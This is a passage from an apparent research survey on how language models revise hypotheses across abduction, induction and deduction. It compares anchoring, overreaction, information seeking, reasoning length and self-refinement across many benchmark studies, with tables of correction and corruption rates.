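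Writing out a chain of thought helped most when the explanation followed from linking several facts. It raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 13.3% to 68.0% on NeuLR, a set of formal logic problems. Chain of thought often hurt when the model had to propose something more open-ended. It lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 76.7% to 64.7% on a dataset about mechanisms in materials science.

The judging model also divided the written reasoning into steps and rated it. For the three strongest models it examined, Salimi and colleagues compared reasoning that led to right and wrong answers:

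| Measure | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the evidence used | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Thoroughness in comparing explanations | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Variety of explanations raised | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Share of steps that considered the correct answer | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Reasoning from evidence to explanation | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The fourth row partly measures whether the answer was right. The others suggest that using the evidence and comparing candidates matter more than proposing many different ones. Direction made almost no difference, although CEDAR-GRPO had rewarded models for it. Longer chains of thought tended to be less accurate, perhaps because harder problems need longer ones.

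In one detective puzzle, someone steals a signed book and later returns it with a note tucked into chapter 16. In one attempt, GPT-5.6-Luna wrongly concluded that a boy called Rusty was the thief because he was interested in that chapter, then interpreted all the other evidence on that assumption. In another attempt, it compared the suspects' opportunities and correctly chose Uncle Ezra, the only one who controlled the book's hiding place. Across the benchmark, wrong answers had more unresolved contradictions than correct ones from the first few steps, before the model had chosen an explanation.

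### Staying with the first suspect

The dataset in which evidence arrives in a fixed order is adapted from AthenaBench, a cybersecurity test. The model has to name the hacking group behind some malicious activity. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns, usually four at a time, and names one group after each turn. All earlier evidence and the model's earlier answers stay in the prompt.

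In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from 40% to 44% accuracy and GPT-5.6-Luna from 24% to 30%, while the other six models ended with the same accuracy they started with. Changing answers more often did not by itself improve accuracy. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and was never right.

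The final answer was right in 79 of the 400 episodes. The models had corrected seven wrong first answers and changed two right ones to wrong ones, so the first answer must have been right in 74 episodes and wrong in 326. They therefore corrected about 2% of their wrong first answers and lost about 3% of their right ones. With only nine changes, the net gain of five could easily be chance.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the first evidence, giving their first explanation too much weight. That may be true, but keeping an answer isn't always a mistake. If voicemail had been only half as likely on a train, forgetting would still have been the best explanation of Ana's absence. Nobody has worked out how much each piece of evidence in AthenaBench should change the answer. The group's profile and motivation also seem to come early, so the first turn may contain most of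 the evidence a model can use. The missing comparison is with a model that gets all the evidence at once. If it also scored about 20%, the problem would be a lack of knowledge about hackers rather than a failure to revise.

The researchers also ran each model through each episode only once and didn't systematically check the judging model's accuracy. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, where it can't be switched off, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length after each turn.

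### Diagnoses that do change

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*. They split 1,035 medical cases into pieces and revealed the pieces one at a time. The model saw the question and the possible diagnoses at the start, and it could wait, answer at any point and change its answer later. In another condition, it received the whole case at once.

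The table covers five of the 11 models tested, on 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed in each direction.

| Model | First answer | Final answer | Whole case at once | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 85% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 80% | 2% |
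| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 80% | 6% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 86.3% | 56% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 53.3% | 15% | 44% |

(Qwen2.5-3B never answered 27% of the cases, and its first two figures leave those out.)

The top three models corrected most of their early mistakes and finished within two points of their accuracy on whole cases, so their early answers did almost no lasting harm. Med42-v2-70B, a medical model that nearly always answered before seeing any of the case, finished 18 points below its score on whole cases. It scored 79.0% when it received the same pieces but saw the question only at the end. Receiving the evidence in pieces therefore seems to have lowered its score by about 7 points, and having the question, and usually an answer, from the start seems to have lowered it by another 11. That 11-point drop is much better evidence of anchoring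 than an answer that never changes.

Models also tended to answer too soon. They gave more than 55% of their first answers within the first two turns, although they had been told to wait for enough information. Laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an answer. When these results came at the second of ten turns, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 75% of cases.

Several differences could explain why these models revised so much better than those in AthenaBench. The models here chose from a list of diagnoses instead of having to think of one. Their exam questions usually contain enough information to settle the answer, and may have been in their training data. The three that did best are also reasoning models, and their reasoning was left on.

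Results are less encouraging on harder cases. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complicated blood cancer cases. The models worked through each case in three rounds, requesting information one item at a time. By the last round, they had corrected 34.4% of the initial diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, but 50.8% of the diagnoses that started out right had become worse.

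The standard rose between rounds, so the second figure isn't a corruption rate in the sense used so far. At first the model only had to recognise the disease, but by the end it had to give the exact molecular subtype and risk category. In one case, models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder and later correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia, but got only partial credit because they left out details of the classification. Stronger models also did much better, with Claude Opus 4.6 correcting seven of its eight initial errors.

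In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models judged how urgently emergency department patients needed care as a conversation with each patient unfolded. The models stayed close to what the patient's main complaint suggested, and on average gave the correct urgency level a lower probability as they learned more. Expert clinicians waited longer before deciding and were more accurate. This is only indirect evidence about abduction, because an urgency level isn't an explanation.

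### Overreacting and letting go too easily

Models that anchor respond too little to new evidence, but models can also respond too much. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell. The models then saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

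The researchers measured each change of belief by how much it multiplied the odds. In Ana's case, the odds of the train went from 0.3/0.7 to 0.55/0.45, so voicemail multiplied them by about 2.8. If a model's updates are the right size, hypotheses whose odds it multiplies by 2.8 should turn out true correspondingly more often. Igoe and colleagues summarised how well updates matched outcomes with a slope, β, which equals 1 when updates are the right size on average and is below 1 when they are too large.

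Every model tested overreacted. Qwen3-30B had a β of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, so its updates were about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities raised Qwen's β to 0.89. Some models also gave earlier results more weight, but less so when they wrote out their reasoning.

Overreaction is compatible with the AthenaBench results. The models there named a single group, so their confidence could swing widely without changing their answer, whereas a stated probability would have shown every shift. They could also see their earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

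Models can also abandon a conclusion they should keep. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten open models simple choices like this one. Candidates A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5. The model must choose whichever candidate has priority, or the one with the highest score if none does. B has priority, so the correct answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score.

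Every model got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Short written reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Across this and three other tasks in which the answer should stay the same, telling five of the models to consider the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by only 3.2 points on average. In some of their written reasoning, models treated the loss of priority as though it ruled B out.

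These problems are deductive, since the remaining facts settle the answer. They still matter for abduction, because evidence for an explanation often turns out to be unreliable and the reasoner has to decide whether the remaining evidence is enough. The models may also have inferred, as people might, that someone who withdraws a statement and repeats the question expects a different answer.

### Choosing what to look for

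As with rival rules, a reasoner who can choose the next piece of evidence should look for one that distinguishes between the leading explanations. In information theory, the uncertainty among explanations with probabilities pᵢ is measured in bits by their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is zero when one explanation is certain. The amount a test is expected to reduce this uncertainty is its expected information gain, calculated as the current entropy minus the average entropy after the test, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

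After the call to Ana, the entropy is 1.32 bits. Suppose her colleague can check the rail company's website, which will report delays with probability 0.9 if she is stuck on a train and 0.1 otherwise. On average, checking would reduce the entropy to about 0.8 bits. Asking who else is late would not reduce it if the answer is equally likely under all three explanations.

In the five interactive datasets of AbductionBench, a judging model rated whether each question or action was relevant to the correct answer. For every model tested, the share of relevant actions fell as the episode went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of this decline comes from comparing different episodes, because only long episodes have late steps, and long episodes tend to be harder. Even an ideal investigator would run out of useful questions. The judge was also given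 the answer, so it may have rated sensible attempts to rule out a rival explanation as irrelevant, such as ringing Ana's home to check whether she was ill.

Episodes that began with a relevant action ended in a correct answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for other episodes. Salimi and colleagues note that this doesn't show that better first questions cause better answers, since a model that understands the case is likely to do well at both.

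A first explanation can also distort the search for evidence. In *CLIMB* (2026), a model plays a doctor who questions a patient with more than one illness. In 216 of the conversations, the patient's opening complaint pointed to one illness, but the patient also had another that was equally severe. After each question, a separate model call read the conversation and estimated how well it supported each diagnosis, without seeing what the doctor suspected. Support for the first illness exceeded support for the second by 8 points at the start and by 16 when the doctor stopped asking questions. Because the separate call had no earlier diagnosis of its own, the increase must have come from the answers the doctor collected. The margins of error are wide (3 to 13 points at the start and 2 to 29 at the end), so the size of the increase is uncertain.

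Models often stopped gathering information before they had enough. In the blood cancer study, they obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the molecular results mattered most. Models that obtained more information were more accurate (correlation 0.69).

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models look for evidence against their own ideas. The task is induction as defined here, but looking for such evidence matters just as much for explanations. A model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule. For up to 45 turns, it guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and is told whether they obey it. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6, and the model guesses "even numbers going up by two" when the rule is "increasing numbers". Trying 8, 10, 12 won't expose the mistake, because those numbers fit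 both rules. To find it, the model has to try numbers that break its guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3, and be told that they obey the real one.

Models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their guess at the rule. Prompts that psychologists had designed to make people consider opposites or two rules at once raised the average success rate of six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. For the five models without long reasoning, one prompt helped a little and the other made results worse. Qwen3-32B found more rules with reasoning switched on (41% against 33%) but proposed a smaller share of tests that went against its guess, so the improvement didn't come from greater scepticism.

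A program can make the choice more systematic. Igoe and colleagues had models pick which of 16 biological experiments to see next. When asked directly, the models reduced uncertainty by at most 0.062 bits with their first choice, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. A program that used the probabilities from a model they had trained to calculate expected information gain reached 0.155 bits. The trained model was no better than the others when asked to choose directly, so the improvement depended on the calculation. They also used a version of the trained model to measure the reduction in uncertainty, which favours this method. The method was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 when they compared the probability given to the correct conclusion after the chosen experiments.

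*ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) describes a way to do something similar in words. The agent keeps a list of rival accounts. Each has a proposed next step and the result the account predicts, so a different result would refute it. Before the agent acts, another model call checks whether the step would distinguish between the accounts and suggests a better step if it wouldn't.

### Explanations that a program can run

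*One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of hypothesis that a program can test directly. Each hypothesis describes items in a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "drug D treats disease E". The system gets a set of items, such as several diseases, and has to find a logical description that fits exactly those items, such as "diseases that drug D treats and that involve gene G". To test the description, a program lists everything in the graph that matches it.

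If O is the set of observed items and A is the set that the description picks out, the Jaccard similarity is

J = |A ∩ O| / |A ∪ O|,

the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the observed diseases are a, b and c and the description picks out b, c and d, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Missing an observed item lowers the score, and so does including an extra one.

The system, HypoAgent, works as follows:

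1. A small model trained for this task proposes a description, and a program calculates its similarity to the observations.
2. If the score is too low, the program breaks the description into parts and counts how many observed items each part covers.
3. It also searches the graph around the observed items for facts they have in common.
4. A language model uses these results to rewrite the description and to give the small model new requirements, such as including a certain drug.
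5. The system scores the new candidates and keeps the best one so far, for at most three rounds.

Gao and colleagues compared the full system with a version without the refinement loop and with an earlier generator that produced three fresh descriptions and kept the best.

| Knowledge graph | No refinement | Best of three fresh | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioKG (biology) | 0.739 | 0.758 | 0.885 |
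| PharmKG8k (drugs) | 0.644 | 0.704 | 0.826 |
| DBpedia50 (general knowledge) | 0.826 | 0.810 | 0.945 |

Refinement helped on all three. Comparing it with three fresh attempts isn't quite fair, because it could produce more than one candidate per round, but on DBpedia50 the system called the small model only 1.76 times per problem on average. How the system used the feedback also mattered. A more free-form agent with the same diagnostic tools and the earlier generator scored 0.718 on BioKG, the same as that generator scored with a single attempt.

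One example shows why the feedback helps. The first description had a similarity of 0.231, and the graph search found a relevant drug. When the system combined that drug with part of the old description, the score fell to 0.083. When it instead had the small model include the drug, the model found a suitable partner for it and the score rose to 1. The system keeps its best candidate, so the failed combination did not lower the final score.

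Gao and colleagues call this abduction, but much of it is closer to induction as this report uses the term, because the system looks for a general description that covers several cases. As in induction, a description must also hold for facts the system could not check, since the feedback comes from an incomplete version of the graph and the final score uses a more complete one. Two descriptions that pick out the same items also get the same score. One might identify the cause that the diseases share and the other a coincidence, and further rounds of refinement would not lead the system to choose the cause.

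Free-text explanations can get a similar check. *PEIRCE* (2025) is a software framework in which a language model can revise an explanation until Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, confirms that the conclusion follows from it. The check covers only entailment, not whether the explanation is true. If "Ana is on a delayed train" and "people on delayed trains miss their meetings" together entail that Ana misses her meeting, Isabelle will accept the explanation even if she is not on a train.

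## Does revision inside a model's own chain of thought follow the same pattern?

In most of the refinement studies so far, the model gave an answer and then received a separate prompt to revise it. A reasoning model can similarly propose a rule, test it and abandon it within one response, before it answers. In the list task from earlier, it might write "take the smallest number", notice that this fails on [6, 2, 7], write "wait", and try "take the first number".

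A model starts and stops revising inside its chain of thought without being prompted. It may have learned when to do this from reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. By contrast, a separate prompt to revise can suggest that the first answer was wrong even when it was right. Revision inside the chain of thought also often leaves no first answer on record, so it is hard to measure how many errors the model corrected and how many it introduced.

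### What a written trace can show

The written chain of thought, or trace, is part of the model's output, not a record of the computation that produced it. A model may reach an answer without writing down how, and it may write "let me check" without the check having any effect. OpenAI and some other companies show users only a summary of the trace.

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined traces from eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which a picture or an arrangement of characters stands for a word or phrase. Solving a rebus is close to abduction, because the model looks for the phrase that would explain the picture. The researchers acknowledge that a trace can't establish whether a model had a real insight, and that an insight may leave no sign in the trace. The traces averaged 154 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.5 and 19,204 for Kimi K3, so GPT-5.5's traces can't contain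 much of whatever work it did.

Guo and colleagues measured how often models corrected wrong answers and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones, in traces that included both a first and a final answer. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | First answer right | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% |
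| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% |

All eleven models finished with a higher score than they started with, but nine gained less than six points. GPT-5.6 Sol's corruption rate of zero is based on at most 18 correct first answers. Models also abandoned good ideas. For example, Doubao 2.1 Pro found 1,084 interpretations better than its current one but dropped 653 of them.

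Guo and colleagues took cases in which a model had a wrong answer and had noticed a conflict in the evidence, then had it continue with or without its earlier reasoning. Removing the reasoning reduced how often Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer from 56.7% to 25.0%, but it found the right answer only slightly more often (18.3%, up from 10.0%). Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong answer 9.1% of the time, down from 47.7%, and found the right one 15.9% of the time, up from 11.4%. The earlier reasoning therefore influenced what came next, but without it the models mostly switched to another wrong answer. Removing it also led them to make more mistakes on puzzles where they had been right.

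### Counting hypotheses on List Functions

Zheng and colleagues counted how many times reasoning models proposed and checked a rule on List Functions. For comparison, the table repeats their result for DeepSeek-V3 with prompted refinement.

| Model | Rounds, easy | Rounds, medium | Rounds, hard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 69.2% |
| o1-mini | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 69.6% |
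| o1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 77.2% |
| o3-mini | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted refinement | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 69.6% |

With prompted refinement, DeepSeek-V3 matched R1 and used about a sixth fewer tokens. The two models are fairly comparable because DeepSeek built them from the same base model. The result suggests that internal and prompted revision can work about equally well on this task. It doesn't show how much revision contributed to R1's score, since that would require testing a version of R1 that couldn't revise. The number of revision rounds doesn't show that more rounds help either, because harder problems lead to more rounds.

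### Games with hidden rules

Reasoning models did much worse than ordinary ones on another test of induction. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Jin, Zhang and colleagues had models read records of play from games based on chess, poker, dice and blackjack and state the rules. Some rules were the usual ones and others were invented, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the real one, and it agreed with the majority of human judges in all 100 cases they checked.

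The test compared four ordinary models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) with four reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3 Mini). Most scored above 90% on the usual rules. On the six invented chess rules, GPT-4o averaged 41.3% and o3 averaged 17.1%. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 30.6%, while a May 2025 version of R1 averaged 16.8%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their training. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its average barely changed, at 41.6%. Writing out some reasoning did no harm there, so the reasoning models' low scores could come from the length of their reasoning or from something else in their training. Reasoning doesn't seem to harm induction in general. The reasoning models did well on List Functions, and Sun and Saparov found that techniques meant to strengthen reasoning moderately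 improved both induction and abduction.

Jin and colleagues divided the reasoning models' errors into three types:

- **Breakdown:** the model asks the wrong questions, such as whether the row and column of a chess square add up to a prime number.
- **Solving:** it asks a sensible question but answers it wrongly.
- **Summary:** it stops at the wrong point or misstates the rule it has found.

Solving errors made up about 80–95% of the classified failures, depending on the game and model. The most common kind was pointless arithmetic. In one trace, the model calculated that a piece had moved about 7.28 squares and concluded that it could move to any square within a distance of about 8.

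They also give a mathematical argument that too much reasoning must eventually do harm. Let Eₖ be the expected squared error after k steps, γ how far each step moves the model's belief, α how well the step addresses the remaining error, and σ² the amount of random noise. If γ, α and σ² are constant, their model gives

Eₖ₊₁ = (1 − γα)²Eₖ + γ²σ².

Jin and colleagues conclude that the error falls and then rises, but that doesn't follow from this equation. With γ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and σ² = 1, an initial error of 4 falls to 1.69, then 0.86, then 0.56, and levels off at about 0.39. Repeated refinement levels off in the same way when its correction and corruption rates are constant. In this equation, more steps increase the error only if it starts below its limit, or if α is zero or negative, meaning the steps don't move towards the answer on average.

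The researchers tried three ways to reduce the errors: a template with instructions to identify the pieces, propose rules and check them; a sample of reasoning that avoided arithmetic; and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on the six invented chess rules, calculated from the published results.

| Model | No help | Template | Sample reasoning | Token limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
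| o3 | 17.1% | 22.3% | 45.1% | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.7% | 18.1% | 36.3% | 16.6% | 41.2% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 10.6% | 13.6% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 29.6% |
| QwQ | 8.6% | 10.3% | 22.9% | 14.0% | 21.6% |

The sample reasoning helped most. It included the remark that there was "no need for math here", a useful hint given the models' most common mistake. The token limit helped o3 considerably and R1 only a little. Even this result doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the prompt also told the model to stop as soon as the answer was evident.

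### Why longer traces contain more mistakes

Long traces often end in wrong answers. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), traces shorter than 256 tokens were right more than 80% of the time, and those longer than 1,024 tokens less than 30%. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several studies in which accuracy rose with trace length and then fell. But hard problems produce both longer traces and more errors, so neither these results nor the link between long traces and lower accuracy in AbductionBench shows that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes.

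*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows how accuracy can appear to fall when no answer gets worse. Suppose a model is working on four problems and has the right answer to three. If it finishes two of those three and no answer changes, accuracy on the problems still in progress drops from 75% to 50%.

They separated the two effects by stopping reasoning models at regular intervals and asking for an answer:

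change in accuracy among unfinished traces = change in their own answers + effect of other traces finishing.

For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on maths problems, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy in the traces that continued rose by 20.0 points, but the traces that finished had been right more often, and losing them lowered the average by 24.4 points. In all six small reasoning models tested, every such decline came from traces finishing.

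Zhou and colleagues also measured the harm directly. They took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. It ended with a wrong answer 3.6% of the time, which is in effect how often all its remaining reasoning corrupted a right answer. From 348 of the 379 points, it ended with the right answer all four times.

At 90 of these points, they inserted a false correction into the trace. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, almost as often as without the false correction (94.4%). This recovery may depend on the subject, since a model can redo a calculation but can't check a guess about a rebus in the same way.

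*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. With no length imposed, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 was right 54.2% of the time when it wrote 6,000–8,000 tokens and 47.3% when it wrote 12,000–16,000. When the researchers forced it to write to those lengths, the figures were 53.8% and 48.2%. The decline without forcing could easily come from harder problems taking longer. The decline with forcing is better evidence that longer reasoning does harm, provided the problems in the two groups were equally hard.

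### Setting the length of the trace

Comparing long and short answers to the same question controls for difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) did this and found that length mattered mainly for questions a model could sometimes solve. On those, a model did best when its reasoning was about as long as in its average correct answer, or slightly shorter. But a model may also write more because it has already gone wrong, so researchers have to set the length themselves to find out whether length itself does harm. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) points out that cutting reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens changes only its length, while switching reasoning off or choosing a different effort level may also change the prompt.

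Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine reasoning models in two set-ups. In one they requested different amounts of reasoning, and in the other they let the models choose their own length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The results differed most clearly on zebra puzzles, which are deductive. When the models chose their own length, nearly all did worse in their longer answers. When the researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did better and five other models showed no clear trend. The longest traces often contained repeated second-guessing, as one would expect from a model that was stuck, so getting stuck probably explains much of the decline in the longer answers.

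Requesting more reasoning did make answers worse on some other tasks. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Claude Opus 4's predictions got worse with more reasoning, as it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress. When the prompt included other students' details and grades, which the models could compare their assumptions with, the amount of reasoning made little difference to how well most models predicted.

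Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to reveal harm from longer reasoning. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. They also controlled reasoning length only loosely, because the models didn't closely follow the amount requested.

Two newer studies of induction from images also found little benefit from more reasoning. In *MMR-Life* (2026), raising the reasoning budget didn't improve induction, though it did improve reasoning by analogy. *StemBind* (2026) compared ten pairs of models with and without reasoning on abstract visual rules. Reasoning used 10–25 times as many tokens and usually helped the models perceive the figures, but it lowered both of the other scores in every pair. Cases in which a model stated a rule and later rewrote it rose from 7.2 to 10.9 per 100. Because this study compared reasoning with no reasoning, it can't show how much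 the length of the reasoning mattered.

There is less evidence about abduction. The closest evidence comes from tests in which models infer what other people think or feel, which is partly abductive. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two of the simpler tests but reduced performance on a harder one, and attributes the reduction to that test's complexity.

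Even where longer reasoning does no harm, other methods may make better use of the tokens. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) got more accurate answers from self-consistency and self-reflection than from letting a model think for longer.

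## Does the kind of reasoning matter, or the quality of the check?

No published experiment appears to have tested the same models on deductive, inductive and abductive tasks with the same rounds of revision. Studies that cover more than one kind of inference measure other things. Abe and colleagues compared single answers to deductive and abductive questions, and Cao and colleagues trained models on one kind of inference and tested them on the others. Sheng, Wen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Generalization Capability of Language Models*, examined whether models generalise to unfamiliar logical rules. Any claim that revision helps deduction more than abduction therefore rests on comparing separate studies that used different models, tasks and feedback.

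### Unlike tasks over several rounds

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested four models with one protocol on very different tasks, although they didn't choose the tasks by kind of inference. The tasks were 50 prompts for scientific ideas, 50 data-science programming problems and 50 hard competition maths problems. After its first answer to a task, each model had eleven more turns to improve its latest output. Some instructions were vague, such as "refine it", and others asked for something specific, such as faster code or more detail in each step.

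The code got worse with repeated refinement. Claude Sonnet 4's first programs passed their tests 90% of the time in the runs where later prompts asked for speed, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. In maths, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 6.9% to 40.5%, with most of the new correct answers coming in the last five turns. Asking for more detail worked best in maths, raising Llama's accuracy to 82%. The ideas, which had no right answer, became more original in the early turns and less feasible later when the prompt asked for novelty.

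The study doesn't establish that deduction benefits from many rounds and programming doesn't, because after the first turn the model was given only its last output, without the original problem. A written maths solution usually repeats much of the question, but a short program may not show what it was supposed to do, so an attempt to speed it up can easily break a requirement that the model no longer has. The models also got no test results in either subject, so the study doesn't show what a better check would do. Llama's gain is also uncertain, because a Gemini model marked all twelve turns together, using the reference answer, and gave Llama's final reasoning an average of only 3.7 out of 10. The scientific ideas aren't abductive in the sense used here, because they started from a keyword and not from an observation that needed explaining.

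Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, kept the problem in the prompt and counted changes in both directions. Their tasks were the Game of 24, sorting words, finding a checkmating move in chess, and problems from two years of the AIME maths competition. They compared Self-Refine and other existing methods with their own, Self-Thought. In Self-Thought, the model writes a template that sets out the problem's variables, constraints and general type, then uses it to solve the problem again. Neither Self-Refine nor Self-Thought has an outside check. The rates below are for one round on the Game of 24, calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

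| Model and method | Before | After | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Self-Refine | 38.8% | 25.5% | 18% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Self-Thought | 38.8% | 87.8% | 83% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, Self-Refine | 17.3% | 33.7% | 33% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, Self-Thought | 17.3% | 37.8% | 37% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Self-Refine | 84.7% | 52.0% | 33% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Self-Thought | 84.7% | 85.7% | 80% | 13% |

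One line of arithmetic is enough to check an answer to the Game of 24, but Self-Refine changed about half of the correct answers to wrong ones. An easy check doesn't help if the model doesn't carry it out. The template may have helped by stating the conditions an answer has to meet. On AIME, though, the template prompt worked less well when the model answered without writing a template first, so the clearer instructions don't explain the whole gain.

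Wan and colleagues also gave templates written by GPT-4o-mini to other models. Llama-3.3-70B's score on the Game of 24 rose from 19% to 100%, but they picked each template from cases where it had led to a right answer, so the choice rested partly on the answer key. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B with a template from another model corrected 4, 1, 1, 2 and 0 wrong answers in five successive rounds and changed 3, 0, 1, 1 and 0 right answers to wrong ones. Most of the changes came in the first round, whereas Javaji and colleagues found most of their new correct answers late. Both studies used competition maths, so the pattern over rounds seems to depend on the procedure, or the marking, at least as much as on the kind of reasoning.

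### Two explanations

One explanation is that the kind of inference determines how an answer responds to revision:

1. Revision improves an answer only by removing an error.
2. The kind of inference fixes what counts as an error.
3. An invalid step is there to be found in the derivation. A rule's failure on an unseen case, or a better explanation that nobody has proposed, is not there in the answer.
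4. Revision therefore helps deduction most and abduction least, even when the feedback is equally good.

The last step doesn't follow from the premises. The third premise is about what a reviser can find unaided, but outside feedback can point out errors the reviser would have missed. The argument also needs a premise that errors in abduction are harder to repair even once the model knows about them.

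The other explanation is that the quality of the feedback determines the response:

1. A round raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.
2. Whether it does depends on how well the feedback separates right answers from wrong ones and locates the mistake.
3. The kinds of inference differ only in how often such feedback exists.
4. Equally good feedback therefore helps all three kinds equally, and better feedback helps within each kind.

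The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) comes close to this view when it concludes that a refinement loop is "only as good as the feedback channel". But the second premise is incomplete, because a model may be unable to act on good feedback.

### Three kinds of inference, three levels of checking

If the kind of reasoning explains the results, they should differ between kinds that have the same level of checking. If the quality of the check explains them, they should differ mainly between levels. The results in the table come from earlier sections. A partial check tests only some of what makes an answer right, and a sound check never accepts a wrong answer.

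| | No outside check | Partial check | Sound check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | GPT-4 on school maths: 95.5% → 89.0%. Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld: 49.8% → 85.5% | Solver runs the model's translation: 54.6% → 78.0% | Lean, PutnamBench: 7.0% → 11.3% |
| Induction | Gains mostly stop after one round | Program runs the rule on known cases, List Functions: 42.4% → 52.8% | Empty |
| Abduction | MalAlgoQA: revising no better than answering again for most models | Search of an incomplete knowledge graph: similarity 0.739 → 0.885 | Open explanations: empty. Four fixed options, with the answer key: 17% to 41% of errors corrected |

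The directions of the gains are more informative than their sizes, which can't be compared because the tasks, models and scores differ and several gains come partly from extra attempts. With a partial check, all three kinds of reasoning improved, as the second explanation predicts. Without one, only deduction improved by a large amount, which is the best evidence in the table for the first explanation.

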